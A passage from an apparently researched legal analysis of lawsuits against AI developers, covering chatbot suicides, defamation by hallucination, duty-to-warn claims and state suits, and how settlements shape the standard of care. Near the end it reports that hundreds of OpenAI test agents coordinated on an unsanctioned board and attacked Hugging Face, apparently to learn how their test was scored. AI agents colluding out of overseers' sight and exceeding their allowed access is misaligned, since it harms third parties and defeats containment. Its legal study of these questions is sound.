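| Negligence | Allowed | What reasonable care required, and whether the company took it |
| Failure to warn | Allowed | Whether a warning would have led Garcia to keep her son off the app |
| Breach of a Florida law on sexual material and children | Allowed | Whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity |
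| Deceptive practices | Allowed | Whether the characters misled Setzer into thinking they were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | Whether access to the app was fair payment for his data |
| Aiding and abetting, against Google | Allowed | What Google actually knew |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | Nothing, unless Garcia had appealed |

The second row matters most for the standard of care. Nobody estimated Hand's three quantities, such as the cost of an age check or how often young users told a chatbot they were thinking of suicide. The company's files probably contain some of that information, and Garcia's lawyers may have seen part of it.

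Causation would also have been hard to prove. Setzer's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and the defendants would surely have argued that something other than the app led to his death. Conway never had to consider Section 230 because the defendants had not relied on it in their motions. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expected lengthy litigation over the questions the settlements left open.

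### Whether a settlement can erase a ruling

A defendant that settles may also want an unfavorable ruling vacated. The Supreme Court made this difficult in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994). A lender that had lost in the Ninth Circuit settled with the owner of an Idaho shopping mall while their dispute was before the Court, then asked the justices to vacate the Ninth Circuit's decision. They unanimously refused, because a party that settles gives up its appeal by choice and because precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants." Only exceptional circumstances justify vacating a judgment after a settlement, and the parties' agreement to request it is not enough by itself. The losing side in *Camreta*, by contrast, had not chosen to end the dispute, which became moot because the child had moved away and was almost an adult.

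*Bonner Mall* concerns judgments under review by a higher court. Trial judges have more freedom with their own rulings, especially early orders like Conway's, which a judge can revise at any time before final judgment. Under California's own test, the state's appeals courts may reverse a judgment at the parties' request only if this is unlikely to harm outsiders or the public and the parties' reasons outweigh the damage to public trust and to the incentive to settle before trial. Meta and Google would have to meet that test if they paid K.G.M. and asked an appeals court to reverse the judgment against them.

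Conway's order remained in place after the settlement, but it has had little chance to influence other judges. In October 2026 Moen still described it as the only substantive ruling among the chatbot cases on federal dockets, so no other federal court had followed or rejected it in a similar suit. State courts may be next to consider the same questions about products, speech and duty, in suits that families have brought against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

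A later judge could still use the order despite its weak authority. Conway herself quoted a recommendation from *T.V. v. Grindr*, a suit in her district over the design of a dating app, to support her view that an app's design can be a product. She acknowledged in a footnote that Grindr had objected to the recommendation, that the parties had then agreed to end the suit, and that the trial judge had never adopted it.

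A case that settles later can give other developers much more guidance. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup granted part of Anthropic's request for summary judgment, ruling that training a model on the books was fair use. He refused to excuse the company's permanent library of pirated copies and left that claim for trial. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling. Like Conway's order, Alsup's ruling binds no other judge, and two days after he issued it, a colleague in the same district criticized part of his reasoning. But Alsup had evidence of how Anthropic obtained and used the books, so other developers could see which conduct was likely to cost them money. Conway had only allegations,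 so developers can learn from her order that they may owe a duty, but not how to meet it.

### Changes to the app for minors

Character.AI made its main changes for minors before it settled. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages twelve and over. When Garcia's suit became public that October, the company announced a reminder after an hour of use and messages directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. In December, days after the Texas suit, it announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls, which it began to introduce in March 2025.

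Pressure on Character.AI increased in the autumn of 2025. In September, three more families sued, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and Garcia (2025) testified before a Senate committee. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on October 13, and two weeks later a group of senators proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25.

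The first two suits probably prompted the changes Character.AI announced within days, or at least the timing of the announcements. The cause of the ban is less clear. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. California's law required measures such as a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it did not require companies to exclude minors. Character.AI announced the ban more than two months before the settlement, but the prospect of a trial may have influenced its decision.

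The ban could also become evidence against other developers. In *Benavides*, General Motors' limits on its own driving system helped the plaintiffs argue that Tesla had a workable alternative. A family suing over another chatbot could cite Character.AI's ban in the same way. Courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent, but that rule does not usually protect its competitors. The defendant could reply that Character.AI went bankrupt within a year of the ban. The family could answer that the company had been losing money on computing long before the ban.

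## Walters v. OpenAI: a negligence ruling that the developer won

Conway had only Garcia's allegations to consider. Two days before her order, a Georgia judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* ruled on evidence of how OpenAI had built ChatGPT and found that the company had taken reasonable care. Walters sued for defamation, a false statement that harms someone's reputation, and the claim was unusually weak. But the case reached judgment, and the decision is one of very few that apply a negligence standard to an AI developer's precautions.

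### The invented accusation

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist at the gun news site AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against Washington State's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint instead. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary in which the foundation's treasurer was accused of embezzlement. The summary identified the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

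Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the real complaint. Within an hour and a half he knew the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI that June. In January 2024, the court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss the suit. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons, so it gave other developers no guidance. After discovery, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI's motion for summary judgment on May 19, 2025. A month earlier, a law clinic at New York University had asked the court to open the sealed parts of the file. Neither side objected, according to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025). A settlement during discovery would probably have kept that evidence private.

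### Why the claim failed

One of Cason's three independent reasons for ruling against Walters was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Georgia law requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as describing actual facts, and Cason considered what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have thought. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, OpenAI's terms of use warned of this, and ChatGPT had just told him it could not read the document. A reader who knew nothing about the foundation might have believed the accusation. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us*, adds that this part of the reasoning may become harder to sustain as people trust AI more.

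Walters also had no damages. He admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for any loss. Georgia law ruled out punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. In the blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman argues that Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he made that admission.

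The remaining reason was that Walters could not prove fault. Cason held that he was a public figure, so the Constitution required him to prove "actual malice," meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He had no evidence of that. Cason could have stopped there, but she also held that he could not prove ordinary negligence.

### What Cason said about reasonable care

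In a Georgia defamation case, a publisher is negligent if it does not take the care a reasonable publisher would, given the skill and experience normal in its profession. Walters offered no evidence of what procedures such a publisher would have used, or that OpenAI's were worse. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters did not try to rebut him. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes Cason's conclusion that OpenAI "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT." She relied on the company's industry-leading efforts to reduce errors and its repeated warnings to users.

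Walters also argued more broadly that the release itself was careless. His lawyer said a prudent person would not unleash "a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others," according to the ABA Journal. Cason replied that this rule would make a developer liable for every mistaken answer no matter how much care it took, which would be strict liability, not negligence.

The judge was right that knowing about some errors cannot be enough to establish negligence, since every carmaker knows that some of its cars will crash. But a court can also ask whether the developer failed to take a particular precaution that was worth its cost.

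One possible precaution is a check that stops ChatGPT from summarizing a web page it has not opened. If Walters had shown that OpenAI could have added this check cheaply in 2023, Cason would have had to compare its cost with the harm it would prevent, as in Hand's formula. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* presented evidence of this kind, but Walters did not, so Cason's finding of reasonable care rests mostly on OpenAI's evidence.

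Scholars disagree about what developers should take from the ruling. AEI published a favorable reading, in which the ruling encourages AI companies to disclose their products' flaws and work on reducing errors. Goldman is more doubtful. He argues that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard it has to meet, and that smaller developers may struggle to match it. He also argues that if warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, nobody will ever win one against a developer that posts them.

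The second doubt also weakens AEI's reading. A warning costs almost nothing, so a developer that can rely on warnings alone has less reason to spend money on making answers more accurate. Warnings may also protect people less when the injury is physical. A warning can protect a defamation victim by making readers doubt what they see, but in the overdose example, a general notice that the assistant makes mistakes would not tell the user which dose was wrong.

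### Whom the ruling binds

Cason is a state trial judge, so her ruling binds only Walters and OpenAI. A Georgia appeals court could have turned her reasoning into binding precedent or rejected it, but there is no sign that Walters appealed. The state normally allows 30 days to appeal, and Tedone's review of the case fourteen months later mentions no appeal. Law360's *Man Allegedly Defamed By ChatGPT Appeals Attorney Fee Ruling* (2023) reports that Walters did appeal an earlier decision, in which a federal judge refused to make OpenAI pay his attorney fees after the company moved the case to federal court and then conceded that it could not defend the move.

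Wilson Sonsini (2025), one of the law firms that represented OpenAI, nevertheless called the ruling "precedent-setting." The firm soon had a chance to use the ruling in its defense of Google against a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck.

### Starbuck's two suits

Starbuck first sued Meta, in April 2025, over false statements by its AI. They settled that August, before any court ruled on the law, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on bias in AI.

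He sued Google in Delaware two months later. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted women and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them is true. It asked the court to dismiss the suit, relying partly on *Walters*, but the judge refused in July 2026.

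In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) gave two main reasons for not following *Walters*. Cason had ruled after discovery, with unrebutted expert evidence and proof of which warnings Riehl had seen, whereas Adams had only a complaint. The complaint did not mention any warnings, so she could not tell what warnings, if any, Google's users had read.

Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Starbuck, by contrast, says he complained to Google employees as early as 2023 and wrote to Google's legal department twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements. Adams thought a jury might infer actual malice if the right people at Google received those letters and did nothing.

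Starbuck also offers stranger evidence, alleging that Google's AI admitted to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him and to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot he otherwise accused of making things up. This is a good objection, because a language model can invent a confession as easily as a criminal record. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery. At that stage, Delaware courts require only that a plaintiff's success be possible, a lower standard than in federal court.

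Adams's ruling adds little to the standard of care. Google had assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory, and she did not decide the question. She also had no reason to discuss negligence, because both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) still discussed the malice theory as an open question that September.

### Wolf River and other claims against Google

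Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, brought the suit most likely to test negligence. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, some customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such suit. The company blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results.

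Wolf River has almost everything that Walters lacked. It can point to readers who believed the statement, including a customer who canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the statement was false. It told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) points out that Wolf River also seems not to be a public figure, so it would probably need to prove only negligence. A court would then have to decide what a reasonable company does to keep its AI from reporting lawsuits that don't exist.

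So far the parties have mostly litigated over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed the deadline by about two months.

In a third suit, a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's claim proceed in September 2026. Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says AI Overviews falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his new allegation that the false statements continued until late September, long after he had told Google about them. Like Starbuck's case, this one could lead a court to decide what a developer must do after someone reports a specific error. All three suits against Google appeared to still be open in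 December 2026, with no reported trial or settlement.

Google lost an early ruling in Germany in 2026, when a Munich court ordered it to stop linking two publishers to scams in AI Overviews. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that the court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. Cason had accepted a similar argument about Riehl, who had seen repeated warnings, whereas the Munich judges found that nothing in the overview suggested it might be unreliable. The order is a temporary injunction, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), and Google said it would appeal. The order concerns responsibility for a false statement and does not define reasonable care.

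### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A Canadian tribunal did find a company careless over a chatbot's answer. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travelers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay when Moffatt applied.

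In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

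The Air Canada decision binds no other court, and it concerns a company that used a chatbot, not one that developed the underlying model. The tribunal did not say how accurate the chatbot had to be or how Air Canada should have tested it. Air Canada lost after offering little evidence about the chatbot, just as Walters lost after offering little evidence about the precautions OpenAI should have taken.

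### Whether defendants choose the cases they can win

*Walters* and *Moffatt* show that AI cases do not always settle. They do not disprove the narrower claim that high-stakes cases settle, because Walters sought no compensation for any loss and Moffatt's loss was a few hundred dollars.

Repeat-player theory predicts that defendants take to judgment the cases they expect to win, so that early doctrine favors them. This prediction is harder to test, but OpenAI's conduct fits it. The company fought a plaintiff who had lost nothing, and lawyers now cite the result. The law firm Benesch reads *Walters* as an early sign that courts are skeptical of such claims.

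The cost of the defense is another clue to why OpenAI didn't settle. Goldman counted at least six defense lawyers from three firms. If they cost $1 million, a defendant facing no other suits would have saved money by paying Walters $100,000 to drop the case, even if it was certain to win. A developer that expected many similar claims had a reason to spend the $1 million. But it is not publicly known whether OpenAI offered Walters anything, or whether he would have accepted.

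The simpler explanation is that the claim was weak. Almost any defendant would have beaten it, and one win isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI chose carefully which case to litigate or just faced a bad lawsuit. Even if courts favored neither side, the developer would win the first judgment half the time. Air Canada's behavior also counts against the theory that companies choose their test cases carefully. A company doing so would have paid Moffatt the few hundred dollars. Air Canada instead got a ruling that customers of any company with a chatbot can cite.

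A win over a weak claim may not help developers much. Adams could easily distinguish *Walters* because Starbuck alleged much that Walters had not.

Google's American cases should provide better evidence of whether defendants settle strong claims and litigate weak ones. Starbuck has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and his lawyer has acknowledged that it may be hard to identify the two people who asked him about the false statements. Wolf River has identified specific losses and probably has a lower standard to meet. If defendants do choose cases this way, Google will settle with Wolf River and take Starbuck's claim to judgment, and the Minnesota courts will lose their chance to decide what reasonable care requires.

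## OpenAI: coordinated family suits and suits by state governments

OpenAI litigated *Walters* to judgment against a plaintiff who had suffered no loss. The families who now blame ChatGPT for deaths and breakdowns have much stronger claims, and there are too many of them for OpenAI to end the litigation by settling with one. Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first of these suits in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. By December 2026, several dozen more plaintiffs, ten American states and a Canadian province had sued OpenAI. No court had issued a reported ruling in any of these suits on how careful the company should have been.

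### One proceeding in San Francisco

In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had also represented Garcia, filed seven more suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco. A week later they asked California's courts to put all eight before one judge, as the courts had done with the social media suits. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, and so did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her.

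Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve suits, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen. Murphy paused them all until the state assigned a judge to run the proceeding. During the pause, nobody could argue over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, which delayed the first ruling on whether OpenAI owed these users a duty. The Raines had the oldest suit and the most to lose from waiting. OpenAI had already made its own request for a pause.

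The proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, brings together suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August he appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and said he would restructure the team if its members failed to work together.

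Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count about a dozen complaints that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed in California's state courts before October 14, plus four more filed that day. If all of them join the coordinated proceeding, it will have at least twenty suits. By early December there was no report of a ruling on a demurrer, a choice of test cases, a trial date or a settlement. The Raines had by then waited more than fifteen months, over twice the seven months Garcia waited for her ruling.

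### The design of GPT-4o

The original eight suits all concern GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, and harm that arose in or after April 2025. Five are about deaths. In the other three, the plaintiffs survived and say the chatbot caused them to have delusions.

In their petition to join the cases, the plaintiffs attacked five design choices in GPT-4o: it remembered intimate details from earlier conversations, used human mannerisms to convey empathy, mirrored and affirmed users' feelings, pushed users to continue a conversation, and was available at any hour, so it could take the place of other people. Under Conway's distinction in *Garcia* between design and words, the memory would count as design more easily than the affirmation, which consists of words.

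National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises the further problem that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, which makes it hard to propose a safer design. This is less of a problem for flattery than for most faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model too flattering, so plaintiffs can argue that the company knew about the fault and was able to build a less flattering version.

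The Raines also allege that OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They say the company used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. If a jury believes this, the burden in Hand's formula is small, because OpenAI had already paid for the technology. OpenAI could reply that cutting off a suicidal user carries risks too.

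In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Plaintiffs would normally have to get a figure like this through discovery.

California's product liability law could give the plaintiffs an advantage that Walters lacked. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision by the state's highest court, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The plaintiff does not have to prove that a better design was worth its cost. Walters lost partly because he had no evidence about precautions, but under *Barker* the defendant must supply that evidence or lose. *Barker* also lets a jury find a product defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect,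 and the Raines rely on that test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

Four of the families make a different argument, negligence per se, under which a defendant that broke a safety law is presumed to have been careless. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If this argument succeeded, the families could win without a ruling on which precautions OpenAI should have taken. But a judge would first have to decide whether a company can "deliberately" encourage a suicide through software.

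Two later suits resemble the overdose example. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, says ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with the herbal drug kratom on the day he overdosed. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, and they accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. A court that accepted the comparison between ChatGPT and a doctor could apply the existing standard of care for doctors. These may be the easiest ChatGPT suits to decide on the facts, since an expert can say whether a dose was safe.

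### OpenAI's defenses

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI said that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These are mostly arguments about causation and blame, which juries usually decide. They do not settle whether a careful company would have relied on a rule that teenagers could easily ignore.

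OpenAI's other defenses raise questions of law, which Schulman could decide before trial. In the coordinated case, the company has described ChatGPT as a "software based service," according to the National Law Review. If Schulman agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims fail and *Barker* no longer helps the plaintiffs. Kuhl took that view of social media apps but let negligence claims continue, and Schulman could do the same. The National Law Review predicts that AI companies will also invoke Section 230 but says that defense is very unlikely to succeed.

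OpenAI has already argued, in a separate group of suits over a school shooting, that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). This argument is serious against claims about ChatGPT's words but much weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because a judge could require that call without restricting what the chatbot writes.

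### The Soelberg case in two courts

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Hagens Berman, the law firm for his estate, says he had spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT in the preceding months and that it repeatedly affirmed his delusions. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court that December, according to Fortune (2025). Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, through different lawyers.

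OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit while the first went ahead. Federal judges can do this in exceptional circumstances if a state case would resolve the whole dispute. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

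The ruling does not change the standard of care, but a second judge may now have to decide what duty OpenAI owed a delusional user. Even if OpenAI settled every suit in Schulman's court, it would still face the claims of Soelberg's estate.

### Two shootings and the duty to warn

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI has admitted that it had banned her ChatGPT account over worrying conversations and that she got around the ban by opening a second one (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI did not tell the police before the attack. In April, families filed seven suits in San Francisco's federal court, alleging negligence and a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026). By September, Global News had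 counted 37 claims (*Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

American tort law does not generally require anyone to warn about another person's plans. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents*, in which a student told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later did. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. As in *Dittman* and *Lemmon*, the precedent came from an appeal by plaintiffs who had lost at first. The parties then settled.

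A chatbot company resembles a therapist in some ways, and the Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT became their son's confidant and therapist. But a therapist has a few dozen patients, while ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025. If OpenAI's filters flagged only one user in 10,000 for violence, its staff would have 70,000 people to review every week. Nearly all of them would be harmless, and a duty to report everyone flagged would send police to the homes of people who were, for example, writing crime novels.

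That objection is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI's staff had already found the account and banned it. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* describes the province's own suit, which alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police. If this is true, the extra precaution would only have required calling the police.

The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is harder for the plaintiff. In Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The judge would normally apply Florida law, and a Florida appeals court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in 1991. A victim's family has also alleged negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends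 a car to a drunk driver. It usually requires that the lender had some reason to see the danger. Rulings in both cases could show how much a developer must know about a user before it has to act.

In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions arguing that the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, rather than in California. If the judge agrees, no American court will decide whether the company should have called the police. The suits would probably also be worth less, because Canadian courts cap compensation for pain and suffering at about half a million Canadian dollars. OpenAI could try the same argument against Charbel Habib, who lives in Lebanon and sued in San Francisco over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias.

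OpenAI does not seem to have been eager to settle the Tumbler Ridge suits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed thirty of them on the company's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), though this is one side's account of private talks. The company also asked for the shooter's chat records to stay sealed and lost, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Less may therefore stay secret after a later settlement than after the Character.AI settlements.

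### Why paying one plaintiff no longer prevents a ruling

In the overdose example, a repeat defendant would pay up to $8.5 million to settle a case that a one-off defendant would settle for at most $3.5 million. The repeat defendant would pay the extra $5 million to avoid a ruling. If twenty other users have similar suits, settling one suit doesn't prevent a ruling, because any of the others may still lead to one. The developer's limit then falls back toward $3.5 million. The user wants at least $4.5 million, so her case goes to trial.

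Even if each suit is likely to settle, they are unlikely to all settle. Suppose each of twenty suits has a 90 percent chance of settling before a judge rules on the developer's duty. If the settlements are independent, the chance that all twenty suits settle before such a ruling is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. For forty suits, it is about 1.5 percent.

Suits against the same company do not settle independently. A few firms represent most of the families suing in San Francisco, and Schulman's leadership team gives OpenAI a small group to negotiate with. When deciding whether to coordinate suits, California judges must consider how likely the suits are to settle without coordination.

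One agreement can remove nearly all the plaintiffs at once, as Merck's Vioxx settlement did. Merck could withdraw unless at least 85 percent of eligible claimants accepted. Participating lawyers had to recommend the deal to all their eligible clients and, as far as ethical rules allowed, stop representing anyone who refused. Clients could still refuse, but they would then need a new lawyer for litigation that most other claimants had left. These terms had an effect on hundreds of lawyers similar to what Johns-Manville achieved in 1933, when it had to silence only one.

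A similar agreement with OpenAI could restore the $5 million premium, because the plaintiffs could together sell something that none of them can sell alone. GPT-4o would also suit such an agreement because most adults' claims about it will expire by early 2028. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and Californians usually have two years to sue over an injury or death. After the claims expire, few new plaintiffs could bring the question back to court, though other users could sue over newer models.

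### Ten state governments

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, in suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims in parallel. Mediators would have to satisfy nine attorneys general rather than a single lead counsel.

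The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. The states cite the age ratings on its app, its largely abandoned nonprofit status and an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

A consumer protection claim depends on whether a company's conduct matched its words. A developer that openly admitted it hardly tested its model might not have deceived anyone, and one that exaggerated could lose even if it was careful. These suits therefore define reasonable care only indirectly. But to prove a mismatch, the states must show how OpenAI tested its models, and a family could use that evidence in a negligence suit.

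California's suit is closer to a negligence claim. It concerns a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents during a test of their hacking skills. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's argument that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The eight states also mention the incident, and Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

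| Plaintiff | Allegation | What a ruling could say about care |
|---|---|---|
| Florida and the eight October states | OpenAI misled the public about safety | What a developer may promise |
| The October states | OpenAI mishandled children's data | How to check ages and get consent |
| Iowa, in its separate count | OpenAI tested autonomous agents improperly | How to run such tests |
| California | Poor safeguards led to the break-in | How securely to contain agents |
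| British Columbia | Leaders refused to notify the police | When to report a user |

### What states and families want from a settlement

Large bills and the wish to keep a dead relative's messages private give families reasons to settle early. But some families want more than money. The Raines asked for a court order requiring age checks and parental controls, and Charbel Habib wants OpenAI to explain why its product talks to children at all, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Such families are harder to settle with, but a single family has little power to make a company change its product for everyone.

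A state has that power and can wait. Its attorney general, like OpenAI, litigates repeatedly and can use precedents in later cases. But attorneys general also want results they can announce before an election, and a settlement can include detailed product rules that a jury would not write. Meta's agreement with the states is an obvious model.

Settlements with families and with states could therefore leave different gaps in the law. Other developers learn almost nothing from a settlement with a family. A settlement with a state usually gives them a public list of measures that one company accepted, but the list may include some that reasonable care doesn't require and omit others that it does. Settling with the states would not normally end the families' personal injury claims.

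### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Nobody told them to break in, so this is a good case for examining who is responsible for an autonomous agent's actions.

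Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but it would face several obstacles. The economic loss rule could defeat a negligence claim for money spent investigating the intrusion. The federal computer crime statute lets victims of hacking sue, but it generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI would say it never intended any. Courts hold employers responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, and a judge would have to decide whether to extend that idea to software. The two companies also have good reasons to resolve the matter quietly, since they may need each other's business.

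People whose data was on a compromised server would have to show a concrete injury, as in the data breach cases. Ordinary negligence law would be much more useful to someone physically injured, such as a patient in a hospital whose computers an agent had disabled. State governments can often act without proving that any particular resident lost money, which may explain why California sued first.

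Contracts will keep some claims over agents out of court, mostly claims by OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI's consumer terms in the United States require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker resolves the dispute and sets no precedent. A business whose AI agent deletes its database will probably also have accepted a limit on damages. These terms would not bind Hugging Face's users or the hospital patient, who would not be parties to them.

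In California, an arbitration clause accepted only by a person who has since died generally does not bind relatives who sue for their own loss, but it may bind the dead person's own claim, which passes to the estate. Minors can often cancel contracts they have signed. State attorneys general have not agreed to any arbitration clause. A company's partners may also have trouble relying on its terms. In an antitrust case described in Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft send ChatGPT users' claims to arbitration.

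### A suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

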